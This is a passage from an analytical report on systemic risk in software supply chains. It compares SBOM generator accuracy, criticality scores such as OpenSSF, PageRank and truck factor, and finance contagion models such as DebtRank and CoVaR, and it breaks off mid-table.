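Bhuiyan and colleagues ran four generators on 10,000 popular GitHub projects. They also established the true dependencies of 600 of these projects, using the installation tools for Python and Java and the lockfiles for JavaScript. Each cell in the table gives the average share of true dependencies that a generator found, then the share of those that it listed with the right version.

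| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57%, 22% | 38%, 54% | 87%, 90% |
| Microsoft | 66%, 70% | 98%, 96% | 80%, 89% |
| Trivy | 32%, 27% | 55%, 82% | 27%, 67% |
| Syft | 34%, 31% | 37%, 74% | 40%, 69% |

Microsoft's tool is nearly perfect for Java. For Python, GitHub's tool found just over half of the dependencies and gave the right version for about a fifth of those it found. Only 34% of its Python entries were actual dependencies.

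Versions are often missing because developers named a package without specifying its version. This was the case for 62% of 9,575 Python entries without a version in GitHub's lists. Without a version, a search for flaws is less precise. A database query for one version of the Python package setuptools returned two known flaws, while a query without a version returned six. GitHub's tool also leaves out the direct and indirect dependencies of any package whose version it doesn't know. If the bed program's developers hadn't specified a version of the document package, the list would omit the image package and the unpacking library.

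Some of the apparent gaps are harmless. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects with complete lockfiles. Syft listed 44% of the dependencies and Trivy 33%, close to the figures in the table, while a third tool, cdxgen, listed about 99%. Much of the difference arose because Syft and Trivy leave out packages that developers use only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 others. These omissions matter little to a hospital that wants to know what runs on its server. But Syft included development packages for other projects, so two vendors using the same tool can produce lists that cover different kinds of packages.

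When Prado and colleagues deleted the lockfiles, in which developers keep an exact record of dependencies, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists. Careless buyers might take an empty list to mean that a product has no dependencies. Missing files are probably common outside popular projects, since Tamanna and Uddin could assess only 494 of their 904 construction projects. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) shows that Syft and Trivy can produce identical, complete lists when they have the right lockfiles to copy from.

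Lockfiles don't help with components that never came through a package manager. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) wrote two small packages, built them into test programs in different ways across six languages, and ran five generators on the programs, for 225 runs in all. Most of the generators found packages that came from a package manager. None detected a package whose source code had been copied into the project, and none detected calls to the operating system's C library. According to Prado and colleagues, cdxgen can detect a copied file if its name includes a version, as in jquery-3.2.1, but it labels such results as its least reliable. Generators may well miss bundled libraries, such as the libxml2 inside igraph, for the same reason.

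All of these tests used open-source code or small test programs. Commercial SBOMs could be more accurate, because a vendor that runs a generator during its own build has better information than an outsider scanning a public project. They could also be less accurate, because a buyer usually has no source code to check them against.

Omissions matter because CISA wants a buyer, such as a hospital, to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product if the component isn't on its SBOM. Suppose half of the hospital's programs contain the unpacking library. If a generator finds the library only 40% of the time, a program whose list omits it still has a 38% chance of containing it. If the generator finds it 98% of the time, the chance is about 2%. At the 40% rate, the list is of little use for ruling a product out, though it still helps when it names the library.

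It's unclear how many buyers use SBOMs. Bhuiyan and colleagues summarise two studies of the question. In a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, many were unfamiliar with SBOMs or unsure how to use them. The other study, based on interviews and a survey, found limited adoption and poor tools for reading the files. Both studies are several years old, and neither measured how many buyers who receive an SBOM search it.

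### Looking for Java4Shell

Java4Shell was a good test of these lists because organisations had to search their inventories for bundled copies of Java. Foojay divides the search into four questions and warns that the usual scanners cover only the first one or two. The right-hand column adds what an SBOM could contribute.

| Question | What an SBOM could contribute |
|---|---|
| Is there a Java runtime, and which build is it? | The answer, if the list includes runtimes |
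| Does that build contain the flawed code? | The answer, if the version is exact |
| Does the server's processor use that code? | Nothing, because this depends on the hardware |
| Can an attacker's data reach it? | Nothing, though the vendor could address it in a VEX file |

Official bodies disagree about what counts as a component. As Reichmann and colleagues read them, the US executive order includes the standard libraries that come with a programming language, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't. The flawed Java code supports a feature of Java's standard library. If that reading is right, a vendor might be able to comply with the European law with a bill of materials that omits the part of its product that mattered in November. Courts and regulators may read the Act differently.

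The exact version also matters, since the flaw first appeared in OpenJDK 17.0.6. An entry that reads "Java 17" doesn't show whether the build is safe or vulnerable. Several suppliers publish OpenJDK under names such as Temurin, Corretto and Zulu, so a search for "OpenJDK" could miss many copies.

Nobody seems to have measured whether organisations with SBOMs found Java4Shell faster than those without. CISA asserts that SBOMs significantly shorten the response to a new flaw but gives no data. Anchore, which sells software for managing SBOMs, makes a similar case in *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497)* for a flaw in Node.js, the runtime for JavaScript on servers. It says readers can find every affected copy with the SBOMs they already store. A faster response is plausible, since searching a database takes minutes and asking 200 vendors takes weeks, but the search finds only the copies recorded in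 the database.

A government could run a fair test without much difficulty by copying Durumeric and colleagues' Heartbleed experiment. It would give SBOMs to half of its agencies, then time how long each agency took to list its affected systems and check how many it missed. US agencies already have to keep inventories, so the experiment there would show what SBOMs add to an ordinary inventory.

An SBOM can also be out of date. Woolwine, who works on product security at the security company Rapid7, distinguishes the software developers declare, the software they build and the software that is running. These often come to differ, so a team may fix a library in its source code while an old copy keeps running on a server. Cloud services make this worse, because a provider may change its software many times a day. Vought's memorandum therefore tells agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud platform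 to ask for one that describes the system in use.

### From one product to many organisations

Even a perfect SBOM describes only one product. The bed program's SBOM would show that it contains the unpacking library, but not that 60 hospitals run the program, that 20 of them have the upload page switched on, or that the same library is in a bank's cheque scanner. To estimate how many organisations could fail together, someone has to pool the SBOMs of many products, match them to records of who runs each product and version, and find out which service would stop if that product failed. Vendors hold the SBOMs, and their customers hold most of the other information.

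Lists are hard to pool because generators describe the same component differently. Reichmann and colleagues found three names for one Java package. Prado and colleagues found a JavaScript package whose version appeared as 0.1.3 in one list, as a 40-character code in another and as a download address in the third. The producer's name would help match such entries, but none of the three generators filled in the supplier field, and *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool tested was less than 20% accurate on it. *sbom-unifier* (2026) proposes a framework for combining lists from different tools, partly because no single tool fills in every field.

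Incomplete records hide shared exposure more than individual exposure. Suppose a vendor's SBOM includes the unpacking library 80% of the time, the pooled data match its name correctly 80% of the time, and the hospital's records show the right product and version 80% of the time. If these errors are independent, the pooled data identify 51% of the organisations that have the library. They identify both members of only 26% of the pairs that share it, and correlated failure depends on those pairs.

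Correlated errors could be worse. If no generator recognises a copied library, it would be missing from the whole pool and would look safe. Conversely, when many vendors use a generator that wrongly lists the same popular package, their products appear to share a component they don't. And if hospital vendors mostly used Syft while bank vendors used Microsoft's tool, some of the measured difference between the two sectors would come from the tools. The 2026 minimum elements include the generator's name and version, which at least lets researchers check for this.

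### A register, and what attackers could learn from it

Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to an official plan for pooling SBOMs. It lets national authorities request the SBOMs for a whole category of products and share anonymised totals, so that the EU can assess its dependence on particular components. The pooled data would improve on maps of package registries because it would cover commercial products.

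But such totals count products, not the organisations that run them. A library in one product that every hospital uses would appear less important than one in ten products that hardly anyone buys. Once the authorities have removed the product names, nobody can correct this by accounting for how many customers each product has.

The United States had part of the necessary infrastructure. In 2024, CISA opened a shared repository for attestation forms and supporting documents under the memoranda that Vought later withdrew. Agencies may still use the resources from that period but no longer have to. A government that combined such a collection with its agencies' inventories could learn a lot about its own shared components without asking any private company who its customers are.

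It would be sensible to start with one sector. A health ministry might cover most hospitals by collecting SBOMs for the 20 most common products and each vendor's customer list. In finance, European firms already give their supervisors a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which could serve in place of the customer lists. A few hundred hospitals and banks would be enough to show whether the two sectors share components as often as the registry maps suggest.

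Attackers could also use such a register to look up the components that the most hospitals depend on, search those for flaws with AI, and know in advance whom to attack.

The NTIA answered a milder version of this objection in 2021, when critics called SBOMs a road map for attackers. It replied that attackers don't need SBOMs, because they can attack indiscriminately or work out a product's components themselves. This is convincing for a single product's SBOM. Whoever planted the xz backdoor didn't need an SBOM to choose a target, and attackers tried PHP2Shell without knowing who was vulnerable.

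The reply is much weaker for a register that also records who runs each product and for which service. An attacker can discover that a website uses PHP by sending it a request, but can't easily discover that eight ambulance services rely on the same library inside an internal dispatch program. An attacker who stole the register would see such shared dependencies in every sector at once. AI makes the theft more useful because finding a flaw in a chosen library now takes far less work.

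However, a register doesn't have to hold all of this in one place. Each organisation could keep its own SBOMs and inventory and answer questions from a regulator, such as "Do you run this library in a service that patients depend on?" The regulator would store only the counts, which are enough to measure concentration. An attacker who stole them would learn which libraries are worth searching for flaws but not where they run. This is compatible with CISA's guidance, which allows limits on who can see an SBOM as long as they don't stop authorised parties from sharing it.

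The counts would still need protection, but keeping them entirely secret would waste them. The two volunteers don't know that hospitals depend on their library. If a regulator told them privately, and paid someone to search the code for flaws and help fix them, defenders would gain more from the register than a thief could.

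## Scores for ranking critical components

A regulator that paid people to search shared libraries for flaws would have to decide which to search first. Criticality scores, which rank components by how much depends on them or how much harm their failure would do, are meant to help with this. The scores in use measure quite different things, and hardly anyone has checked them against what later went wrong.

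### Activity as a sign of importance

The best-known score comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which uses a formula by the programmer Rob Pike. The guide to the scoring tool, Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score*, lists ten signals about a project. Each signal has a value S, a threshold T above which a higher value earns nothing extra, and a weight. The tool first converts every signal to a number X between 0 and 1:

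X = log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))

The score is the weighted average of the ten results. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The table applies the formula to two invented components, our unpacking library and a three-year-old toolkit for building web pages. Programmers mention them equally often.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Library | Adds | Toolkit | Adds |
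|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 180 | 1.00 | 36 | 0.75 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 3 | −0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.26 | 400 | 1.41 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Changes per week | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 50 | 0.57 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 1 | 0.11 | 26 | 0.50 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.06 | 300 | 0.34 |
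| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.08 | 500 | 0.36 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Mentions by other projects | 2 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.95 |
| **Score (sum divided by 8.5)** | | | | **0.29** | | **0.76** |

Even if a thousand times as many programmers' notes mentioned the library, its score would rise only to 0.41. About two-thirds of the positive weight goes to signals of how many people work on a project and how busy they are because, according to the guide, busy projects are more likely to have many users. That is probably true on average, but it fails for finished software. Xz, with its single long-time maintainer, was much more like our library than like the toolkit.

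The tool also measures dependents only roughly, by counting how often the project is mentioned in the notes that programmers attach to their code changes. This works for C and C++, which have no central registry, but the guide describes the method as "hack-ish". The published rankings cover only projects on GitHub.

Users can change the weights (OpenSSF, 2023). Putting all the weight on dependents would remove the preference for busy projects, but the ranking would then depend entirely on the count of mentions. The default weights also matter because others adopt the formula, including the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*.

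### Missing data

Many scores treat missing data as zero, according to *the mismeasure of open source* (2026), a blog post by a developer who has supplied data to most of the current scoring projects. The same blog's *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026) describes a dashboard that showed 10,467 downloads in a year for curl, a data-transfer tool with roughly 20 billion installations. The figure came from the developer's own database and was correct for the few channels that report downloads, but curl mostly reaches users as part of Linux systems and other products, which don't report them.

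Some scores rank only the most downloaded packages. This may leave out libraries like curl, and the results don't show that they are missing.

Dependent counts are also hard to compare between languages. A tiny JavaScript helper can have tens of thousands of recorded dependents, while a C compression library built into every browser may have a few dozen. This is because C programmers often copy the library's code or list it in files that registries don't scan.

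These errors roughly cancel out for most modern packages on GitHub, as *the mismeasure of open source* acknowledges, but they add up for old C libraries. These libraries tend to have few recorded downloads and dependents, their developers often discuss changes on mailing lists instead of GitHub, and their code changes little because the file formats they read stopped changing years ago. A score that is accurate for the average package can therefore be badly wrong for these libraries, which are among the most widely shared components.

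Project activity is also getting easier to fake. Coding agents can now make routine changes on a schedule under a person's name, so an abandoned project may look well maintained. An attacker could use the same method to make a project look healthier than it is.

### Position in the network

Scores calculated from a map of dependencies avoid the preference for busy projects. The simplest counts dependents. PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, also takes account of how important those dependents are. In the version that Ogenrwot and colleagues used for Java, the score of package v is

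PR(v) = (1 − a) / N + a × [sum of PR(u) / d(u)]

The sum covers every package u that depends directly on v. N is the number of packages, d(u) is the number of u's direct dependencies, and a is usually 0.85. Each package therefore divides most of its score equally among its direct dependencies. The image package passes 85% of its score to the unpacking library if that is its only dependency, but only about 4% if it has 20.

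This division makes sense for web pages but not for flaws. A program with 20 dependencies is as exposed to a flaw in any one of them as a program with only that dependency. PageRank therefore scores a library too low when its dependents also rely on many other components.

Betweenness is worse for this purpose. It measures how many of the shortest paths between other packages run through a given one. The unpacking library depends on no other package, so every path that reaches it ends there. Its betweenness in a plain map of packages is therefore zero, even if the whole registry depends on it.

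In Ogenrwot and colleagues' map, the top ten by PageRank and the top ten by betweenness have no entry in common. The PageRank list contains only three packages because each version has its own entry, and six of the ten entries are versions of one Apache Felix package. Log4j ranks ninth by betweenness but is not in the PageRank top ten. This does not show that betweenness could have predicted Log4Shell, because the map dates from almost three years after the flaw became public.

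In *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs*, Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues (2025) used Katz centrality, which counts direct and indirect dependents but gives distant ones less weight. Unlike PageRank, it does not divide a package's score among its dependencies, so it is better suited to shared flaws. They also used a better dependency graph, covering the 82,011 packages of the Linux system NixOS, including C libraries. More than half of the 165 top projects they examined were written in C.

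The map still has some odd results. Haskell came second among the languages because its programmers spread basic functions over many small packages. Emacs, a text editor, had 5,951 dependents compared with 663 for curl, but few people would expect a flaw in Emacs to do nine times as much damage as one in curl. Many packages probably need Emacs only when they are being built.

### How many people can leave

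A component may be important without being fragile. The truck factor, or bus factor, is the number of maintainers who would have to leave before a project stalled. Rolf-Helge Pfeiffer's 2021 method, cited by Tsakpinis and colleagues, combines the truck factor with PageRank to find projects that many others rely on but few people maintain.

This combination is sensible because the OpenSSF score counts a large number of contributors as a sign of importance, so it gives lower scores to the projects that a low truck factor would flag. Researchers can't directly observe how many people a project could survive losing, so they estimate it from who wrote the changes. Tatschner and colleagues count the people who together made 80% of the changes, and found a median of six among their top projects. Other formulas give curl a truck factor of one because its founder made more than half of its changes,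 even though dozens of other people are active.

A truck factor doesn't measure whether the maintainers are exhausted or honest. For xz, a truck factor based on recent contributions would have risen from one to two when the attacker began doing useful work.

### The effect of better maintenance

Tsakpinis and colleagues' map of Python packages leads to a different kind of ranking, by how much a change in one package's maintenance would matter to the rest. Their measure is

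impact = change in maintenance score × number of packages affected

The affected packages are the package itself and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The maintenance score comes from OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automatic check of how projects work that is separate from the criticality score. An archived project gets 0, and one with at least one change a week over the past 90 days gets 10 (*Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, 2026).

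The model estimates the effect of a package's score rising to 10 or falling to 0. Suppose the unpacking library has a score of 2, a busier library has a score of 9, and each affects 50,000 packages. Raising the unpacking library's score to 10 has an impact of 400,000 (8 points × 50,000 packages), compared with 50,000 for the busier library. If maintenance stopped and both scores fell to 0, the impacts would be 100,000 and 450,000. A neglected library therefore ranks high for funding, which corrects the main fault of the OpenSSF score. However, a finished library that needs no changes also ranks high, because the model does not distinguish it from a neglected one.

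About 80% of the total impact comes from 730 packages, 0.1% of the registry. The table compares them with the top 730 by PageRank and with the packages covered by three existing schemes for supporting maintainers.

| How the packages were chosen | Number of packages | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance model | 730 | 80% | 82% |
| PageRank | 730 | 70% | 85% |
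| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 26% | 38% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 23% | 39% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 28% | 37% |

The model does well here partly because the measure of success comes from the model itself. Nobody has checked whether supporting these 730 packages would prevent more flaws, or get them repaired sooner, than supporting a different 730.

Tsakpinis and colleagues report a 41% overlap between the packages selected by the model and by PageRank, which is the number of shared packages divided by the 1,035 that appear on either list. The two lists share 425 packages, or 58% of each, so they agree more than the 41% suggests. Over the whole registry, the rankings agree only weakly, with correlations of 0.17 for improvement and 0.28 for deterioration, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of that disagreement probably concerns packages that nobody would choose to support. For deterioration,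 which is closer to the danger of correlated failure, PageRank's selection does slightly better than the model's.

Ranking packages by downloads gives yet another order. Downloads have a correlation of 0.31 with PageRank, so a funder who switched from one to the other would change many of the packages it supports.

### Ranking from part of the network

All these network scores assume a fairly complete map, but a regulator with SBOMs for some hospital programs would have only part of one. *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (Niu, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be learned from a partial map.

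The paper's main software example is Bioconductor, a collection of packages for analysing biological data. The paper maps 2,030 of these packages and 9,496 dependencies, and treats 1,416 of the packages as end products. Cutting one link, which makes GenomicAlignments unavailable to rtracklayer, causes 342 of the end products (24%) to fail. The authors picked this link as an illustration, and the average link matters much less. Failure here means only that someone could no longer install or rebuild the package, so a copy already running in a laboratory would keep working.

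Niu and colleagues imitated a partial inventory by picking some end packages and tracing everything those packages needed. In 1,620 artificial networks, tracing 7.24% of the end packages was enough on average to reveal 90% of the origins, the components at the bottom that need nothing else. Getting a stable ranking of the links required tracing 87.7% of the end packages. A few inventories can show that a bottom-level library exists, but counting how many products share it requires inspecting most of them.

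Real software may be harder to explore than the artificial networks. In Bioconductor, tracing 283 end packages, 20% of the total, revealed only 48 of the 91 origins.

But a regulator may not need a complete ranking. From the same 20% sample, Niu and colleagues used each score to choose the top 5% of the links they had found, then checked how many of the other end packages depended on them. The links chosen by the best score would have caused 99.6% of the damage of the best possible choice from the links they had found. A partial map can therefore work well for finding the worst links in it, but a regulator using it would still miss any dangerous links outside it.

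If this carries over to SBOMs, a health ministry that has them for a fifth of hospital programs could start with the libraries that appear most often. It could not assume that a library is unimportant because it ranks near the bottom or is missing from the ranking. This is an inference, and rankings from real inventories would probably be less accurate, because Niu and colleagues had a complete list of dependencies for every package they traced, while SBOM generators miss some.

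The results also depend on whether substitutes exist. When a component in the artificial networks failed only after losing at least half of its inputs, average damage fell to between 6% and 9% of its earlier level. Substitutes also changed which score worked best. On a map of the Rio Grande's tributaries, where any one surviving route was enough, counting the end points downstream of a link achieved 10% of the best possible result, while betweenness achieved 74%. Betweenness can therefore be good at finding bottlenecks that have no alternative route, even if it is useless for finding a shared flaw.

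### Checking scores against later incidents

Niu and colleagues suggest testing their predictions against packages that developers have withdrawn from Bioconductor, but haven't yet done so. The best available test of a score dates from the period after Heartbleed, when the Linux Foundation wanted to find the next neglected library before attackers did. In *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, Wheeler and Khakimov (2015) gave projects points for risk, including 5 if nobody had contributed in the past year, 4 for one to three contributors, up to 3 for past CVEs, and 2 for being written in C or C++.

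*revisiting the 2015 open source census* compares the resulting list of 428 projects with the following decade.

| Project | Place in 2015 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| expat | 1 | Many flaws; received funding and is now actively maintained |
| rsync | 12 | Six flaws in early 2025, one rated 9.8 out of 10 |
| zlib | 51 | A flaw from 2018 went unnoticed for years |
| libxml2 | 148 | Its only maintainer stepped down in 2025 |
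| xz | 254 | Backdoor in 2024 |
| sudo, polkit, Log4j | Not on the list | Serious flaws, all made public by early 2022 |

The successes near the top of the ranking are weaker evidence than they look, because popular C programs keep having flaws whatever their rank, and people find more flaws in projects that attract money and attention. A fair test would count the flaws attackers later exploited in all 428 projects and check whether the top quarter had clearly more than a quarter of them. The spreadsheet is public, so this would not take long, but nobody seems to have done it.

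The failure on xz came partly from bad data. Xz scored 6 out of 13 because a database listed five contributors in the previous year, but according to the blog, those five were really one person. With the correct count, xz would have scored 10 and ranked above libxml2, which scored 8.

Human reviewers came closer, putting xz on a list of about 40 especially risky projects and calling it "Vital". OpenSSF's page about the report, *Census I Whitepaper*, highlights this. But the reviewers wrote the same comment about gzip, tar and zlib, and left xz out of the eight projects that worried them most. They recognised that a flaw in xz would be serious, but did not predict one.

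Wheeler and Khakimov recommended using a score to choose which projects people should examine, and never claimed that the numbers alone could decide which components were critical. The later Linux Foundation and Harvard census also stated that its results were not a definitive list of the most critical packages, as Wheeler (2020) notes in *Census II Report on Open Source Software*.

Scorecard did produce a warning about xz. On the day the backdoor became public, jvt.me's *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz* (2024) reported a code-review score of 0, because nobody had reviewed 29 of the last 30 sets of changes. But a warning helps people choose between projects only if it is fairly rare, and low scores are common on at least one other Scorecard check. A study cited in *Forecasting the Maintained Score* found that 69% of the dependencies it examined scored 0 for maintenance. Researchers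 have also studied whether Scorecard results predict the number of reported flaws, but that number is a poor measure of harm because it depends heavily on who is looking for flaws.

### Services, substitutes and repair time

None of these scores includes the services that rely on a component. Nor do the scores in regular use consider whether an organisation could manage without the component, or how long a fix would take to reach it. A regulator could combine all three in a rough measure:

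priority = organisations with no substitute × importance of the service × days until the fix arrives

Suppose the unpacking library is in a bed program at 60 hospitals, and a fix takes 30 days to reach them through the intermediaries. A page-styling package is on 3,000 shops' websites, which install its fix within a day. If the regulator counts only organisations, the styling package is 50 times as important as the library. If it multiplies organisations by days of exposure, the library scores 1,800 and the styling package 3,000. If it also decides that a day of exposure at a hospital matters as much as ten at a shop, the library's score rises to 18,000. If 45 of the hospitals can switch to paper for the month, that score falls to 4,500, which is still higher than the styling package's.

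The weight of ten is a political judgement, and a regulator should publish it so that others can try different values. The other inputs depend on evidence. Past repairs give some idea of how long fixes take, and a register of SBOMs and customers could supply the number of organisations. Only the hospitals can find out whether they could manage on paper for a month, preferably through a one-day trial. The measure still leaves out contagion, which DebtRank is designed to capture for banks by following losses from one firm to the next.

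## Systemic-risk models borrowed from finance

Economists have spent decades modelling how banks fail together, and several of their methods could apply to software. Clearing-payment models and DebtRank trace losses from one firm to the next, so they suit contagion. Models of overlapping portfolios describe banks that lose money at the same time because they own the same assets, which is much closer to what happens when a shared component has a flaw. CoVaR measures how badly the whole system tends to do when one firm does badly, whatever the reason.

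### Following losses from firm to firm

When a firm can't pay its debts, its creditors receive less and may be unable to pay their own. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out how much everyone ends up paying. Each firm pays either all it owes or all it has, whichever is less:

P_i = min(D_i, e_i + sum of a_ji P_j)

P_i is what firm i pays, D_i is what it owes and e_i is its own money. The sum covers every firm j that owes money to i, and a_ji is the share of j's debts owed to i.

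For example, a builder owes a supplier $100,000 but has only $60,000. The supplier owes a bank $90,000 and has $20,000 of its own. The builder pays $60,000, so the supplier has $80,000 to give the bank, which loses $10,000. Real debts often run in circles, so what a firm can pay may depend on what its own creditors can pay. Eisenberg and Noe proved that there is always a set of payments in which every firm either pays its debts in full or pays all it has, and that under mild conditions there is only one. Their algorithm starts by assuming that every firm pays in full, finds the firms that couldn't, lowers their payments and repeats. A firm that defaults only in a later round could have paid in full if the others had.

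This model would be useful if a software failure stopped payments. If a flaw prevented a health insurer from paying claims, the model could show which hospitals would run out of money to pay their own suppliers. It is a poor model of the services themselves, though, because they aren't interchangeable in the way that money from different payers is. A hospital can't make up for missing blood results with extra electricity, for example.

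In the clearing model, a firm passes on no loss until it defaults. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, also count damage short of default, because a bank that has lost half its capital is a worse risk for everyone who lent to it. They define the impact of bank i on bank j as

W_ij = min(1, amount j lent to i / j's capital)

Each bank has a level of distress h between 0 (healthy) and 1 (default). Thurner and Poledna (2013), in *DebtRank-transparency*, write out how it changes at each step:

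new h_j = min(1, old h_j + sum of W_ij h_i)

The sum covers only banks that became distressed in the previous step. Each bank passes on its distress once and then becomes inactive, which stops losses from circulating around a loop forever. If v_j is bank j's share of the total economic value, DebtRank is

R = sum of v_j h_j at the end − sum of v_j h_j at the start

It therefore measures the damage that the first failure causes elsewhere.

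Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. The institutions' average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. At that point, many of them could each affect more than 70% of the value in the network despite each holding less than 10% of its assets. The correlation between an institution's size and its DebtRank was always below 0.4.

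These figures are rough because the loans between the banks were confidential. Battiston and colleagues used the banks' shareholdings in one another instead, and took a typical strength of impact from Brazil, the only country with published data. Even in finance, outsiders often lack the data on links between institutions that these models require.

DebtRank is easier to apply to services than clearing payments are, since W can stand for the share of a hospital's work that stops when its laboratory closes. But the original version assumes that distress passes on in proportion to its size, whereas a hospital with a 12-hour water tank loses almost nothing in a six-hour cut and a great deal in a two-day one. *Distress Propagation in Complex Networks* (Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption and applies the resulting model to 183 European banks. An earlier revision, in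 *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015), corrects the original's tendency to underestimate losses on some networks, which matters if a hospital suffers a second wave of disruption after passing on the first.

Thurner and Poledna tested whether publishing DebtRank would make a system safer. In simulations of 100 banks, some cascades brought down as many as 80. When borrowers could see every lender's DebtRank and had to approach the least risky first, no cascade brought down more than 40. A simpler ranking based on Katz centrality, which Tatschner and colleagues used for software packages, worked practically as well, so a regulator with limited data might lose little by starting with it. The policy is harder to apply to software, because a rarely used encryption library may well have more mistakes than a popular one, whereas a loan from a less connected bank is as good as any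 other.

### What one failure reveals about the others

Banks commonly describe their risk by value at risk (VaR), a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. If a bank's 99% weekly VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that in only one week out of 100. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, extend this to the whole financial system. The system's CoVaR is its VaR given the state of one firm, so at the 99% level it satisfies

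chance(system's loss ≤ CoVaR, given firm i's state) = 99%

They then compare a terrible week for the firm with an ordinary one:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when i's loss equals its VaR − CoVaR when i's loss is at its median

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from the weekly share returns of listed US financial firms between 1971 and mid-2013, about 2,200 weeks. A firm's own VaR was a poor predictor of its ΔCoVaR. They also built a forward-looking version from features such as a firm's size and borrowing. The value of this version at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR during the financial crisis that followed.

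Adrian and Brunnermeier warn that ΔCoVaR is not causal, because it combines losses that firms pass to each other with losses from a common source. Suppose that, among the 100 organisations in the earlier model, a shared flaw has a 4% chance each year of becoming usable, and an attack then has a 50% chance of working at any one organisation. If the hospital does not fail that year, the 95% CoVaR for the other 99 is zero failures. If the hospital fails, the flaw must have become usable, and the CoVaR is 58 failures. The hospital's ΔCoVaR is therefore 58, although it caused none of those failures.

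Protecting that hospital would not help the other 99, so ΔCoVaR is the wrong basis for deciding whom to protect from a common flaw. It is more useful as a warning, because one unexplained failure is strong evidence that others are in danger.

Software also lacks the share-price data that these models use. Ministries and most hospitals have no share price, and a fall in a company's shares after an outage reflects investors' opinions as well as the damage. Outage records, like those of Parametrix for technology companies and Tully and colleagues for hospitals, might replace share prices. Three years of daily readings would include about 11 days in the worst 1%, which is enough to study ordinary bad days but far too few to study an outage as large as CrowdStrike's.

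### Owning the same assets

Two banks that have never dealt with each other can still fail together if they own the same bonds. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, draw this as a network with banks on one side, assets on the other, and a line from each bank to everything it owns. A bank survives as long as

sum of (units of asset a that it holds × fall in a's price) ≤ the bank's capital

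If a bank's losses exceed its capital, it sells all its assets at once in a fire sale. In the simulations, selling 10% of all the holdings of an asset lowers its price by 10%. The lower price may ruin other banks, whose sales then lower the prices of more assets.

The simulation had 10,000 banks and 10,000 assets, and each run began with a 35% fall in the price of one random asset. Each bank had 80% of its balance sheet divided equally among its assets, and capital equal to 4% of its balance sheet. A bank with k assets, including the one that fell, therefore loses 28%/k of its balance sheet, and it fails immediately if k is less than seven.

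One bad asset could bring down much of the system only when diversification was within an intermediate range. If banks owned very few assets, their portfolios hardly overlapped and the failures died out, and if they owned many, no single price fall could ruin them. Near the upper end of the range, large cascades were rare, but when one occurred it ruined almost every bank.

This structure fits a shared flaw better than the other models do. If we replace assets with components, a flaw in the unpacking library reaches every organisation linked to that library, whether or not they do business together. On a DebtRank map, a hospital and a bank with no dealings have zero impact on each other, so the model would treat their failures as independent however much software they shared.

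Only the first half of the model, in which one bad asset hits all its owners, applies directly to shared software. The fire sale does not, because a hospital's failure doesn't make the unpacking library any worse for the bank. It may even protect the bank by warning people to install the fix. A partial equivalent to the fire sale is the rush for the same few specialists, as happened after Log4Shell.

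Diversification also works differently. A bank with 20 equal holdings loses at most a twentieth of its portfolio when one becomes worthless, but a program with 127 components may fail completely because of one. More assets eventually make a bank safer, while more components usually give a program more ways to fail. The loss from a component therefore needs a different formula:

L(c) = sum of v_i d_ic

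Here v_i is the value of organisation i's service, and d_ic is the share of that service it loses if component c fails. If the organisation cannot provide any of the service without the component, d_ic is 1.

Gualdi, Cimini and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk*, test whether two portfolios have more in common than chance would produce. In records of institutional investors from 1999 to 2013, the proportion of such overlaps rose steadily before the financial crisis and peaked when it struck. They point out that the method works for any network that links two kinds of things, as this one links investors to securities. If a bank and a hospital each used 100 of 1,000 equally popular software components, chance would give them about 10 in common. Sharing 25 would be strong evidence of something other than chance, such as a common vendor.

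The test is useful for finding where sharing comes from, but it should not determine which overlaps to worry about. A flaw in one of the ten components they share by chance would affect both organisations as much as a flaw in any other component they share.

*Systemic Risk* (2019), a review of network methods, mentions a measure by Cont and Schaanning that weights portfolio overlaps by liquidity, meaning how easily investors can sell an asset without lowering its price. A similar measure for software could weight overlaps by repair time. An overlap in code deep inside medical equipment would then count for much more than one in a web component that everyone patches within a day.

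### Four organisations and three components

A small invented example combines the two kinds of model. Component A is the unpacking library, and B and C are other components. The last column divides 100 points among the four services by how much harm a day without each would cause.

| Organisation | Uses A | Uses B | Uses C | Service value |
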